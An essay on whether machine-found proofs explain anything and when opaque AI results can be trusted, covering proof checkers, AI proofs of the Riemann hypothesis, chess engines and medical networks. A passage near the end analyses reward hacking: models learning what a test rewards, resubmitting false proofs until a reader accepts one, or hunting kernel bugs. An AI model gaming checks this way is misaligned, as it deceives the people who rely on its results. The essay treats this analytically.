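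Steiner held that an explanatory proof rests on a property that characterizes something in the theorem, and that a reader can see how the result depends on that property. A reader can test this dependence by replacing the numbers. In the pairing proof for the sum of whole numbers, the property is that the numbers are evenly spaced, which gives every column the same total. The first n odd numbers are also evenly spaced, and each column adds up to 2n, so the sum is n². The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are not evenly spaced, and the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17, so the argument fails. Induction proves the formula for the sum of squares as readily as the one for whole numbers, provided the formula is already known. Steiner added that induction characterizes the set of all whole numbers, which the theorem does not mention.

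In 2009 the philosopher Marc Lange gave a different reason for denying that a proof by induction explains its result. An induction can just as well start at 5 and run both up and down. If both versions explained the formula, the cases n = 1 and n = 5 would each be part of the reason for the other.

Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs fail Steiner's test even though they answer everything a reader could reasonably ask, such as the proof that a continuous curve which starts below a line and ends above it must cross the line. They suspected that whether a proof explains depends on what the reader wants to know. They are probably right that no single test fits every proof, but Steiner's works well on computer proofs. For example, if we allow a third color in the Pythagorean triples problem, the solver has to start over.

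More of the four color theorem can be explained than one might expect. On the surface of a doughnut, Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 0 instead of 2, so the charges 6 − d in a triangulation add up to 0 instead of 12. This guarantees a vertex with six or fewer neighbors, instead of five or fewer. One can remove that vertex, color the rest in the same way with seven colors, and put it back, because its neighbors use at most six colors. Seven colors are therefore enough on a doughnut. Heawood proved this in 1890 and also found a map there that needs seven. The same argument on a flat map gives six colors. This shows why the answer changes with the surface, and Kempe's chains explain why flat maps never need more than five colors. Only the last step, from five colors to four, depends on the long list of configurations.

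### Understanding and truth

The Fields medalist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed only if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem had little to do with doubt that the theorem was true. Some critics did distrust the computer, though, and others distrusted the hand calculations. His view better describes the period since 1997, when hardly anyone has doubted the theorem but people have still looked for another proof.

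His own career gave him better evidence. In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians had left the subject, although many questions were still open. He concluded that he had given them theorems without the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into lectures, notes and background theory and proved fewer of the results himself, and the field grew. This is one man's account of two fields, but it shows that correct theorems can discourage other people from working on a subject even when a human proved them.

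Yehuda Rav went further in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined a computer called Pythiagora that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question, and thought it would be a disaster for mathematics. He held that mathematical knowledge consists mainly of the methods and concepts in proofs, and compared theorems to headlines. His example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Attempts to prove it have produced methods that number theorists use on many other problems, and Pythiagora's answer would not have produced them. The mathematician Terence Tao gave the same reason for prizing the Riemann hypothesis in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. He expected a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

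Endgame tablebases have given chess players a Pythiagora for small endings for decades. As Rav would have predicted, the tablebases alone did not give players methods that fit Michie's human window, but Nunn found such methods by querying them for years. A mathematician with Pythiagora could likewise test a guess in seconds and find out which conditions of a theorem are necessary. Rav shows that a list of true statements would be a poor substitute for mathematics, but he is less convincing when he treats the list as a threat to mathematics.

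Knowing that a statement is true is useful even without knowing why, because people can build on it. According to Hindustan Times, large parts of number theory and some results in computing assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. One of these results is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Rabin turned into a random version. If the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every n that is not prime fails Miller's test for some number up to 2(ln n)². About 106,000 trials would then show with certainty whether a 100-digit number is prime, and anyone could run them without knowing why the hypothesis is true. The practical gain is small, since Rabin's 50 random trials are quicker and leave negligible doubt, but the theorem is better because it removes that doubt.

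Buzzard told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that some papers already have 20 authors who each understand their own part while nobody understands the whole, and he did not object to this. Those authors can, however, ask one another about any part.

Before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer asked several mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted and no person could understand. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not regard it as a proof for himself, while de Moura, the creator of Lean, said he would call it a great achievement. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that people may fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is too complicated to read in a lifetime. If it were badly explained, mathematicians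 would set to work on it. If it were too complicated to read, they would only become surer of something they already believed, and their work would hardly change.

### Whether some truths have only long proofs

Theorems of Litt's second kind must exist. Suppose a program could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one. Another program could then decide whether the statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for arithmetic, so no program can calculate the limit either. So for any computable function, however fast it grows, some theorems have shortest proofs longer than the function's value at the length of the theorem's statement.

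This argument doesn't identify a specific theorem, but Kurt Gödel's methods let us construct one, a sentence G of arithmetic that means "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If G had such a proof, G would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, G is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove G, by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and finding that none is a proof of G. But because G is true, any proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

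Yet the proof of G given here takes only a few lines, because it assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. The length of a theorem's shortest proof therefore depends on the system, and can be enormous in one and short in another.

The same thing happens with SAT solvers. They work mostly by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into one. For example, "x is red or y is red" and "x is blue or z is red" together give "y is red or z is red". In 1985 Armin Haken, a son of Wolfgang Haken, studied the statement that eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes, along with its versions for more pigeons. He proved that the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, although people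 can see at once by counting why the statement is true. Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that short proofs exist if they may define new variables. The certificate format that Heule and colleagues used for the Pythagorean triples allows such definitions, but a solver has to find useful ones.

The 200 terabytes measure what one solver needed with one way of reasoning. To show that the theorem has no short proof, someone would have to rule out every short proof that accepted mathematics allows. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so nobody can check them one by one. Armin Haken's method for ruling out short proofs works only because resolution is such a restricted form of reasoning.

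General results about the difficulty of mathematics do not show how hard a particular theorem is to prove either. Dean and Naibo treat the search for proofs as a single problem with infinitely many instances, that of deciding whether any given statement follows from the axioms. They argue that this problem is inherently difficult for computers for the same reason that it is for people. The results they rely on classify the whole collection of statements. A single statement has no difficulty in this sense, because a one-line program that prints the right answer decides it. Dean and Naibo also list as an open question how closely a statement's logical form tracks the difficulty of finding a proof, which the philosopher Michael Detlefsen called "discovermental complexity".

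They observed in 2024 that computers had so far settled only statements that a finite search can confirm. The Pythagorean result is one, since a program can try longer and longer stretches of numbers until it reaches one that cannot be colored as required. By Robin's criterion, a single number could refute the Riemann hypothesis, but no finite search could confirm it. Alpöge's proof therefore breaks the pattern they described, but their general argument still stands, because proving one hard theorem does not provide a method for proving all of them.

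### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In an infinite sequence of +1 and −1, one can choose a step, such as 3, and add the terms at positions 3, 6, 9 and so on, stopping at any point. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that in every such sequence, sums of this kind get arbitrarily far from zero.

A short argument is enough for a limit of 1. If no sum leaves the range from −1 to 1, then for every step size the first two terms must have opposite signs, as must the next two, and so on. Suppose the first term is +1 (otherwise reverse all the signs).

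1. Step 1 makes the second term −1, and step 2 then makes the fourth +1.
2. Step 1 makes the third term −1, and step 3 makes the sixth +1.
3. Step 1 makes the fifth term −1, and step 5 makes the tenth +1.
4. Step 1 makes the ninth term −1.
5. Step 2 now requires the twelfth term to be −1, as the opposite of the tenth, and step 3 requires it to be +1, as the opposite of the ninth.

So every sequence breaks the limit within twelve terms. In February 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa of the University of Liverpool used a SAT solver to study a limit of 2. It found a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within the limit and produced a certificate that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. The certificate took up about 13 gigabytes, and journalists compared its size with that of Wikipedia. For a limit of 3, the solver found sequences of more than 13,000 terms but did not find a maximum length.

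In September 2015 Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved the conjecture for every limit in a paper that people can read. A collaborative online project had already reduced the problem, roughly speaking, to multiplicative sequences, in which the term at position a × b is the product of the terms at a and b. Tao used new work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł to show that a multiplicative sequence with small sums must closely resemble a periodic pattern. He then showed that the sums of such sequences still grow.

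One of them shows the difficulty he faced. Its term at position n is +1 if the last nonzero digit of n in base 3 is 1, and −1 if it is 2, so the sequence begins +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1. The sum of the first N terms equals the number of 1s in N written in base 3, so it is 2 for N = 4 (11 in base 3) and 3 for N = 13 (111). Each new record needs an N about three times as large. The sum never exceeds 13 in the first million terms, but it eventually passes every limit.

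Tao's proof explains why the best candidates for a counterexample fail. It also passes Steiner's test, because a reader can see what each kind of sequence does to the sums. But it does not give the number 1,161, and the certificate is still the reason to believe that a sequence of 1,160 terms is the longest for a limit of 2. Tao did not get his proof by studying the certificate. He and others had been working on the general problem in their own way, and would probably have continued without the solver. His proof came nineteen months after the machine's result and explained a more general statement.

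### Condensing a proof that a machine wrote

Radziwiłł, now at New York University, later did extract an explanation from a machine's proof. The papers OpenAI published in October 2026 include two on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they all have real part 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker statement that they all stay at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, by kwnorton, reports that one paper claims no zero has a real part above 7/8, while the other claims a weaker bound of 11/12. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a margin that narrows farther up the strip, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026).

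The specialists who reviewed the proof generally thought it correct, and Radziwiłł said that, in a sense, it implies the great majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis. He also called the papers "horribly written" and said any journal would reject them at once. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later Radziwiłł said he had shortened the argument from 49 pages in OpenAI's version to half a page.

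The idea of such a proof can fit on half a page, but only for a reader who knows the theory it relies on. Radziwiłł was unusually well placed to find the idea because the papers used techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed. Someone new to the field would still need months of study. But the difficulty was clearly of Litt's first kind, a bad explanation, and one expert could fix most of it in weeks.

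Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample to Superinteressante's remark that one has to understand a proof to shorten it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the 17.4-million-line proof, one with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*. Claude wrote all the code and its documentation, and no mathematician had read either version through at the time of release.

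ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers had found that the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of the original code, while the rest built the tools for it. When they deleted everything the final theorems did not use, they saved only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version would not compile. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long proof, looked for simplifications across files, and repackaged it. Some parts needed different arguments, one of which let them drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about prime numbers and Fermat's Last Theorem.

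At 10 seconds a line, the reading time falls from about 24 years to 26 working days, and at a minute a line it would still be less than a year. (The reader would also have to trust or know the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses.) In a letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expected his argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and within five days he was right about the length. The original 17.4 million lines therefore no longer give a reason to think that every proof of the theorem is too long for a human to read. But a reader of the compact code would check that each line follows, and might still not know why anyone should have expected the argument to work.

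### Rubinstein's guide

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, is trying to explain the proof. He used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to it. The second version, of 22 November, had 265 pages, and one central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. He then published a 15-step account of the core argument, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

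One of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. The only whole number between minus one million and one million that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is 0. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible and shows that they cannot be large, which leads to estimates connected with the exponent 1/2. This looks like a counterpart to Stepanov's limit on how often a polynomial can vanish. Alpöge says the chain of theta lifts has length √X for a sum over the primes up to X, and the hypothesis also allows an error of roughly square-root size in counting primes.

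Two other write-ups in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems wrote much of both, and around the beginning of December nobody independent had reviewed either in full. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED Japan, in *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that a joint effort could bring a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. If these drafts turn out to be correct, a version below 10,000 pages already looks achievable.

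The Riemann proof is easier to explain than the Pythagorean certificate in one respect, because it consists of lemmas about things that number theorists study. Tao said it seems to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. Filippo Nuccio thought it contained practically all the number theory of the last 50 years. That is a lot to learn, but each part is already familiar to some mathematicians. The Pythagorean certificate consists of clauses about which numbers are red or blue, and no specialist already knows any of them.

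### Tao's five stages

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept the result, and absorbing it into the field's theory and textbooks. He reached this list by asking what would go wrong if people pursued only the earlier stages. If they only generated proofs, they would produce many wrong ones. If they also verified them, they could end up with correct proofs that nobody can explain, which he described in August 2026 as a possibility that mathematicians might soon face.

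AI and proof assistants speed up the first two stages. In the third, Tao finds that AI systems write with almost perfect grammar but dwell on trivial steps, rush past or even obscure the new ideas, and fail to relate a result to earlier work. Better systems could correct this, and he expects them to improve, but he also sees a danger in polished writing. Human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with frustrated notes Tao wrote when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling with such papers.

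People who find a proof themselves also gain things they do not write down, which Terence Tao calls the "penumbra" of the proof. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* lists expertise, a map of the surrounding mathematics, new research directions, and knowledge of which approaches fail. After the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Tao said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it and compared it to "strip-mining the landscape", as The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports. Thurston had seen something similar happen in the study of foliations.

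The remark was fair when he made it, but Rubinstein's 15 steps already contain ideas that number theorists can try elsewhere. On 29 November the company Axiom announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions of certain other number systems, though its proof takes three outside results as axioms. Number theorists have often had to master a method before they could extend it, but this extension came within ten days, before anyone had reviewed a full account of the original.

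The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that Tao proposed a practical test at the event, "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". Radziwiłł could presumably pass this test for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The forced Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced in September did less well at first. Its 166-page manuscript was "not written for humans", Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), and he thought it would need serious rewriting before it could teach anybody much.

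AI systems may help their users pass the test. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and general plan of a machine-written paper, then fills in the details himself. Tao worked in much the same way on the counterexample that Alpöge and Claude had found in July to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. This can save readers months, as long as they can catch wrong explanations, because Lean checks the code but not the model's commentary.

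The fourth and fifth stages take longest, and Tao thinks authors and their tools can encourage them but cannot complete them. HeadTopics reports that Tao told an interviewer that the four color theorem has long been in graph theory textbooks but still has no conceptually clear proof. Clear proofs of results first proved by hand can take as long to find. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a large number, in 1896. Donald Newman found a proof only a few pages long in 1980, and many courses now teach it.

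## When an unexplained machine result can be trusted

Mathematicians accepted the four color theorem without a clear proof, and many accepted the Riemann hypothesis before anybody could explain Alpöge's proof of it. Someone could use these precedents to argue for trusting AI models in general:

1. People rightly accept some results that nobody can survey.
2. The output of a trained AI model is another result that nobody can survey.
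3. So people may accept the output of a trained AI model too.

Accepting one unexplained machine result does not justify accepting every other. A bank can rightly lend to people its staff have never met because it checks their income and credit history, but those loans are no reason to lend to a stranger who has neither. Similarly, people accepted the result about Pythagorean triples because a program with a correctness proof had checked the certificate. That precedent is a reason to trust an AI model's output only if something comparable supports the output.

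The first premise is true, but fewer results support it than one might think. The mathematicians who accepted in 1989 that no projective plane of order 10 exists were probably right, but later searches found errors in the computation they relied on, so their acceptance of the result is not a good precedent.

The second premise depends on what keeps people from surveying a result.

### Too many steps or no known rule

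In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing mainly about simulations, but Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, connect his definition to the debate about proofs. They take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification. A person may not know these steps because they are out of reach, or because there are too many to check, which is Tymoczko's complaint about the four color proof.

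By this definition, Appel and Haken's reducibility tests, the seven-piece chess tables and the output of a neural network are all essentially opaque, so the second premise is true. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers (weights) learned from examples rather than set by a programmer.

But the definition treats very different obstacles alike. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. The computation would then become transparent, so Humphreys concluded that the need for speed causes the opacity. This is right about Appel and Haken's program. In a slowed-down neural network, however, a person could follow every multiplication and still not know why its weights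 give the right answer, or whether they will do so next time.

### Programs that reason as people do

Duede and Davey base their argument on this difference. They borrow two conditions from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, that people know the rules a program follows and that they can see how the code carries out those rules. Appel and Haken's program meets both. The procedure for training a neural network, which students learn to program in a first course, also meets both, but the trained network meets neither. Duede and Davey conclude that a program that automates human reasoning can pass on a priori knowledge, as Burge had argued, but that a neural network cannot do so directly.

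In one of Duede and Davey's examples, a mathematician trains a network to tell graphs that can be colored with four colors from those that need more. The network has never made a mistake, even on graphs outside its training set. The mathematician then runs it on the graphs from the four color proof, which Duede and Davey count as 1,834, and it classifies them all as four-colorable. They think this gives the mathematician strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but not a priori knowledge of it.

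Even calling this evidence "strong" may overstate it. If the network had classified 10,000 test graphs without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake among the 1,834 graphs is about 42 percent, and a proof by cases needs every case to be right. The calculation also assumes that the 1,834 graphs resemble the test graphs, which nobody has shown.

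The mathematician could do much better by having the network print a coloring of each graph. A short program could then check that the two ends of every edge have different colors. It wouldn't matter how the network found the colorings, or how often it had failed on other graphs.

Duede and Davey apply the same reasoning to proofs. Suppose an AI model writes a proof as a sequence of formal steps, far too long for anyone to read, and a proof checker accepts it. Although the model is opaque, the checker is not, because at any moment people could in principle say which inference it is checking and under which rule. They therefore learn a priori that a correct proof exists, and from this that the theorem is true. If the model outputs only a claim to have a proof and cannot produce one, people can rely only on its track record, as the Martians did with Simon.

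This argument explains why the checker deserves trust better than it accounts for a priori knowledge. The 2026 bug in Lean's kernel gave users a reason for doubt, which they answer with evidence such as the agreement of other kernels. As with the 1976 programs, their belief then rests partly on experience, but that does not make it less secure.

### What the accepted results have in common

The best precedents share three features. People had stated the question exactly, so they agreed on what would make an answer right. The answer was checked by something other than what produced it. And the check was simple enough for a person to examine.

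The Pythagorean triples result has all three features, as does the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. None of them requires anyone to know how the answer was found, so once a kernel has accepted an AI model's proof, the model's weights no longer affect whether the proof can be trusted.

The history of the four color theorem suggests that people wait for these features before they trust a result. Doubts about the proof lasted until 1997, when a program that anyone could run checked the discharging as well as the reducibility.

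### Five kinds of machine result

A machine-written formal proof meets all three conditions once a checker has accepted it and somebody has read the statement. Alpöge's proof meets them easily because experts had already vetted its statement. The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is less secure, because Xena reports that the file containing its statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Until people check the definitions in that code, they know that the kernel accepted a proof but can't be certain what it proves.

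A machine-written proof in prose may have an equally exact statement, but a person has to check it by reading. A reader who works through every step knows the theorem in the traditional way. Before that, other people can rely only on the model's track record, and afterward they can rely on the reader's word. Three papers have been withdrawn from OpenAI's collection, less than one percent of those without Lean code, but this counts only the errors people have found. A second AI model could read the papers faster, but its verdict would be as hard to explain as the proof's origin, and a model trained on similar texts might miss the same mistakes.

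A tablebase entry answers an exact question, and a separate, simple program can check the table, though it could miss an error if both programs misread the rules in the same way. Someone who looks up one position cannot check its entry in isolation, because it depends on the entries for the positions that can follow, so they have to trust the whole table.

Chess engines also judge positions for which no table exists. A typical modern engine searches ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a neural network, and reports a number such as +1.5, which means White is better by roughly a pawn and a half. This score does not establish whether White would win under perfect play. In blocked positions, for instance, engines sometimes report a large advantage although neither side can make progress.

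People can compare an engine's evaluations with endgame tablebases in positions with up to seven pieces and measure how often it favors the wrong side. That error rate is weak evidence of its accuracy in a position with twenty pieces. Engines beat every human player, which is a good reason to follow their advice when choosing a move, but an engine can choose better moves than people and still misjudge who is winning.

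A chess engine sometimes gives an answer that people can check. If it finds a forced mate in five, it can list a reply to every defense, and a simple program that applies the rules of chess can confirm the list. A person can do this by hand if the defender has few choices. Whether to trust an opaque system therefore depends on whether its answer comes with something that can be checked. The forced mate deserves belief for the same reason as a formal proof, but an evaluation of +1.5 does not, because it comes with no such list.

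Of the results considered here, a neural network's medical prediction is the hardest to trust. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a network that estimated the risk that pneumonia posed to patients. It placed patients with asthma in the low-risk group, which was statistically accurate for the patients in the data. But "What is this patient's risk?" had at least two meanings. Physicians expected an estimate that assumed the same care for everybody, while the network's estimate reflected care that had depended on each patient's condition. If asthma patients had done well because doctors treated them more urgently, a hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would remove the treatment that had kept them safe.

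Nobody can check the prediction for a single patient either. If the network estimates a 5 percent risk of death and the patient dies, the estimate may still have been right. The only check is to collect many patients given that estimate and see whether about 50 in every 1,000 die. This test is sound and simple, but it covers only past predictions, so a doctor who relies on the next one has to assume that the network will remain as accurate.

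### Trust based on a record

Durán and Formanek call their defense of such reliance computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, while a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not. On this view, people can have good reason to believe a computer's output without surveying the computation if the computer reliably produces true results.

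They still need some way to tell which computers are reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis: a comparison of different models of the same thing.
- The history of successes and failures with the techniques that the program uses.
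- The judgment of experts.

They consider expert judgment alone a rather weak source, and verification and validation stronger ones. Their example of robustness analysis is two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other treated whole populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. So researchers have better grounds for believing the predicted timing than the predicted size.

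Goldman's theory requires the process to be reliable, but it does not require people to know that it is. Durán and Formanek do require people to give reasons for trusting their methods. They admit that the methods of testing then need support too, and that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. The Kepler proof faced the same regress, which stopped at a kernel short enough to read.

Durán's newer version still considers technical performance, but it puts more weight than before on whether a program incorporates accepted scientific knowledge and whether the relevant community has tested and debated its results. He needs these criteria because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people, and it was about 95 percent accurate. When they assigned the labels at random and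 retrained it, the accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had found some difference between the two groups in the original pictures.

Durán denies that this gives anyone reason to believe that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which a photograph doesn't show. He also suspects that the accuracy would not hold up on a larger and more varied set of pictures. He is surely right about the network. But under a strict reading of "reliable", the network would have passed if its accuracy had held up, and his own version avoids this only because poor scientific support can outweigh good performance. Durán acknowledges that he offers no rule for weighing one indicator against another. Two careful people could therefore apply his account to the same medical network and disagree, so it is a good checklist but not a substitute for checking the answer.

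Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that a device's reliability may depend on its internal features. If so, people need some knowledge of how it works. This is plausible whenever someone wants to use a device in conditions where nobody has tested it.

### When conditions change

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. Because Ariane 5 flew differently, the number exceeded that limit and the software failed. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but that record did not show it would work on a different rocket. Engineers could explain the failure because people had written the program and could read it.

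In medicine too, an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán draws this conclusion from Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He says it had some success in the United States, although he notes reports that IBM exaggerated that success. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark used it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

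*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* treats this as a general problem. An AI system can be reliable over a substantial range of inputs and unreliable over all possible ones, so anybody who calls it reliable has to specify the range. The paper argues that the range should not include every possible input. That is reasonable, since a medical network doesn't need to work on photographs of cats. But the user still has to decide whether the next patient falls within the range, and an opaque system gives little help. One image classifier, for example, learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its users would have taken the range to be all pictures of wolves and huskies, but it worked only on those with the usual backgrounds.

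Humphreys raised the separate problem of rare but serious errors. If a face-recognition program used by the police almost always names the right suspect, one wrong name barely changes its success rate. Humphreys argued that a bad enough mistake should still end our trust. Durán accepts the challenge and replies that such mistakes occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He therefore looks for conditions under which people should suspend or revise their trust. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that the conditions have changed. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

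A formal proof that a kernel accepts can be trusted even if the model that wrote it has never attempted a theorem of that kind. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as to a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, so if the model makes a mistake on an unfamiliar theorem, the kernel rejects the proof.

### When a system has learned to pass the test

A system's record is weaker evidence if the system achieved it by learning what the test rewards. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its score on some measure, so wherever that measure differs from the truth, training favors whatever scores well, whether or not it is true. Buzzard's skeptic had this "reward hacking" in mind. Similarly, a student who has seen the exam questions in advance can get full marks without knowing the subject, and testing the student again with the same questions will not reveal this.

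A reader's acceptance of a proof is weaker evidence when the prover can make repeated attempts. Suppose a careful reader of prose proofs accepts only one in 1,000 false ones. If that reader accepted an honest author's paper, it would be strong evidence that the proof was correct. But if a model that cannot prove a statement submits 1,000 different false proofs of it and keeps whichever one the reader accepts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. The public would know only that a very careful reader had accepted a proof.

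A kernel without bugs rejects every false proof, however many attempts the model makes, whereas a test that is merely accurate loses its value when a system can search for its mistakes. This is the main reason to want a check that people can examine. Real kernels have had bugs, and a model could search for those too, but it would then have to get the same file past several kernels.

The medical network has no such check. If a hospital trains it to match doctors' diagnoses, it will reproduce any mistake the doctors make consistently, and a test against the same doctors' diagnoses will count those mistakes as correct answers. To find them, the hospital needs other evidence, such as what happened to the patients afterward, and even that depends on how the hospital treated them.

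### Reading knowledge out of a network

People can also safely learn things nobody knew before from a trained network if they can turn what they find into an exact statement. Duede and Davey describe a case from 2021 in which mathematicians trained a network on knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. The network helped them notice a connection between an algebraic property of knots and their geometry. Their first guess about this connection held for several large collections of knots, but they later constructed knots for which it was false. If they had relied on the collections alone, they would have kept believing it. They proved a corrected statement, and their proof gives people a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the network.

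Researchers used a language model in a similar way to find a larger cap set. Take lists of eight entries, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, the 256 lists that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set, because three such entries add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all the same, so three lists that did this in every position would be identical. Before 2023 the largest known cap set had 496 lists. The researchers had the model write short programs that generate cap sets, scored the results, and gave the best programs back to the model to improve. One of these programs produced a cap set of 512 lists.

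Nobody has to trust the model here. Any two of the 512 lists determine the only third list that could complete a forbidden trio, so a checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third list is never in the collection. This shows that a cap set of 512 exists. The model's failure to find a larger one is evidence, but not proof, that 512 is the maximum.

Often there is no exact statement to check. Methods for explaining a network's output show the difficulty. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's behavior close to a single input. If a network predicts that a patient has the flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as counting toward the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. This list describes only how the network behaves near that one patient. Sneezing may affect the prediction differently for the next patient, and whether it is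 a sign of flu at all is a medical question that the list doesn't settle.

To learn something about the world, researchers have to make a claim that could be false and test it without the network, which for a drug can mean laboratory work. In 2020 researchers used an AI system from BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defenses against viruses, especially in patients with impaired immune systems, but further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. Scientists could run these tests on the drug without knowing how the system had chosen it.

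Duede and Davey leave open how far people could attach something like a proof checker to opaque systems outside mathematics. Chess suggests that this depends more on the question than on the system. If somebody extracted a rule from a network for deciding which positions of rook against knight are won, a program could compare it with every entry in the tablebase and list the exceptions. If the rule were about when to give up a pawn for an attack in the middlegame, no tablebase would cover the positions. People could only test it in games, where its success would depend on the opponents.
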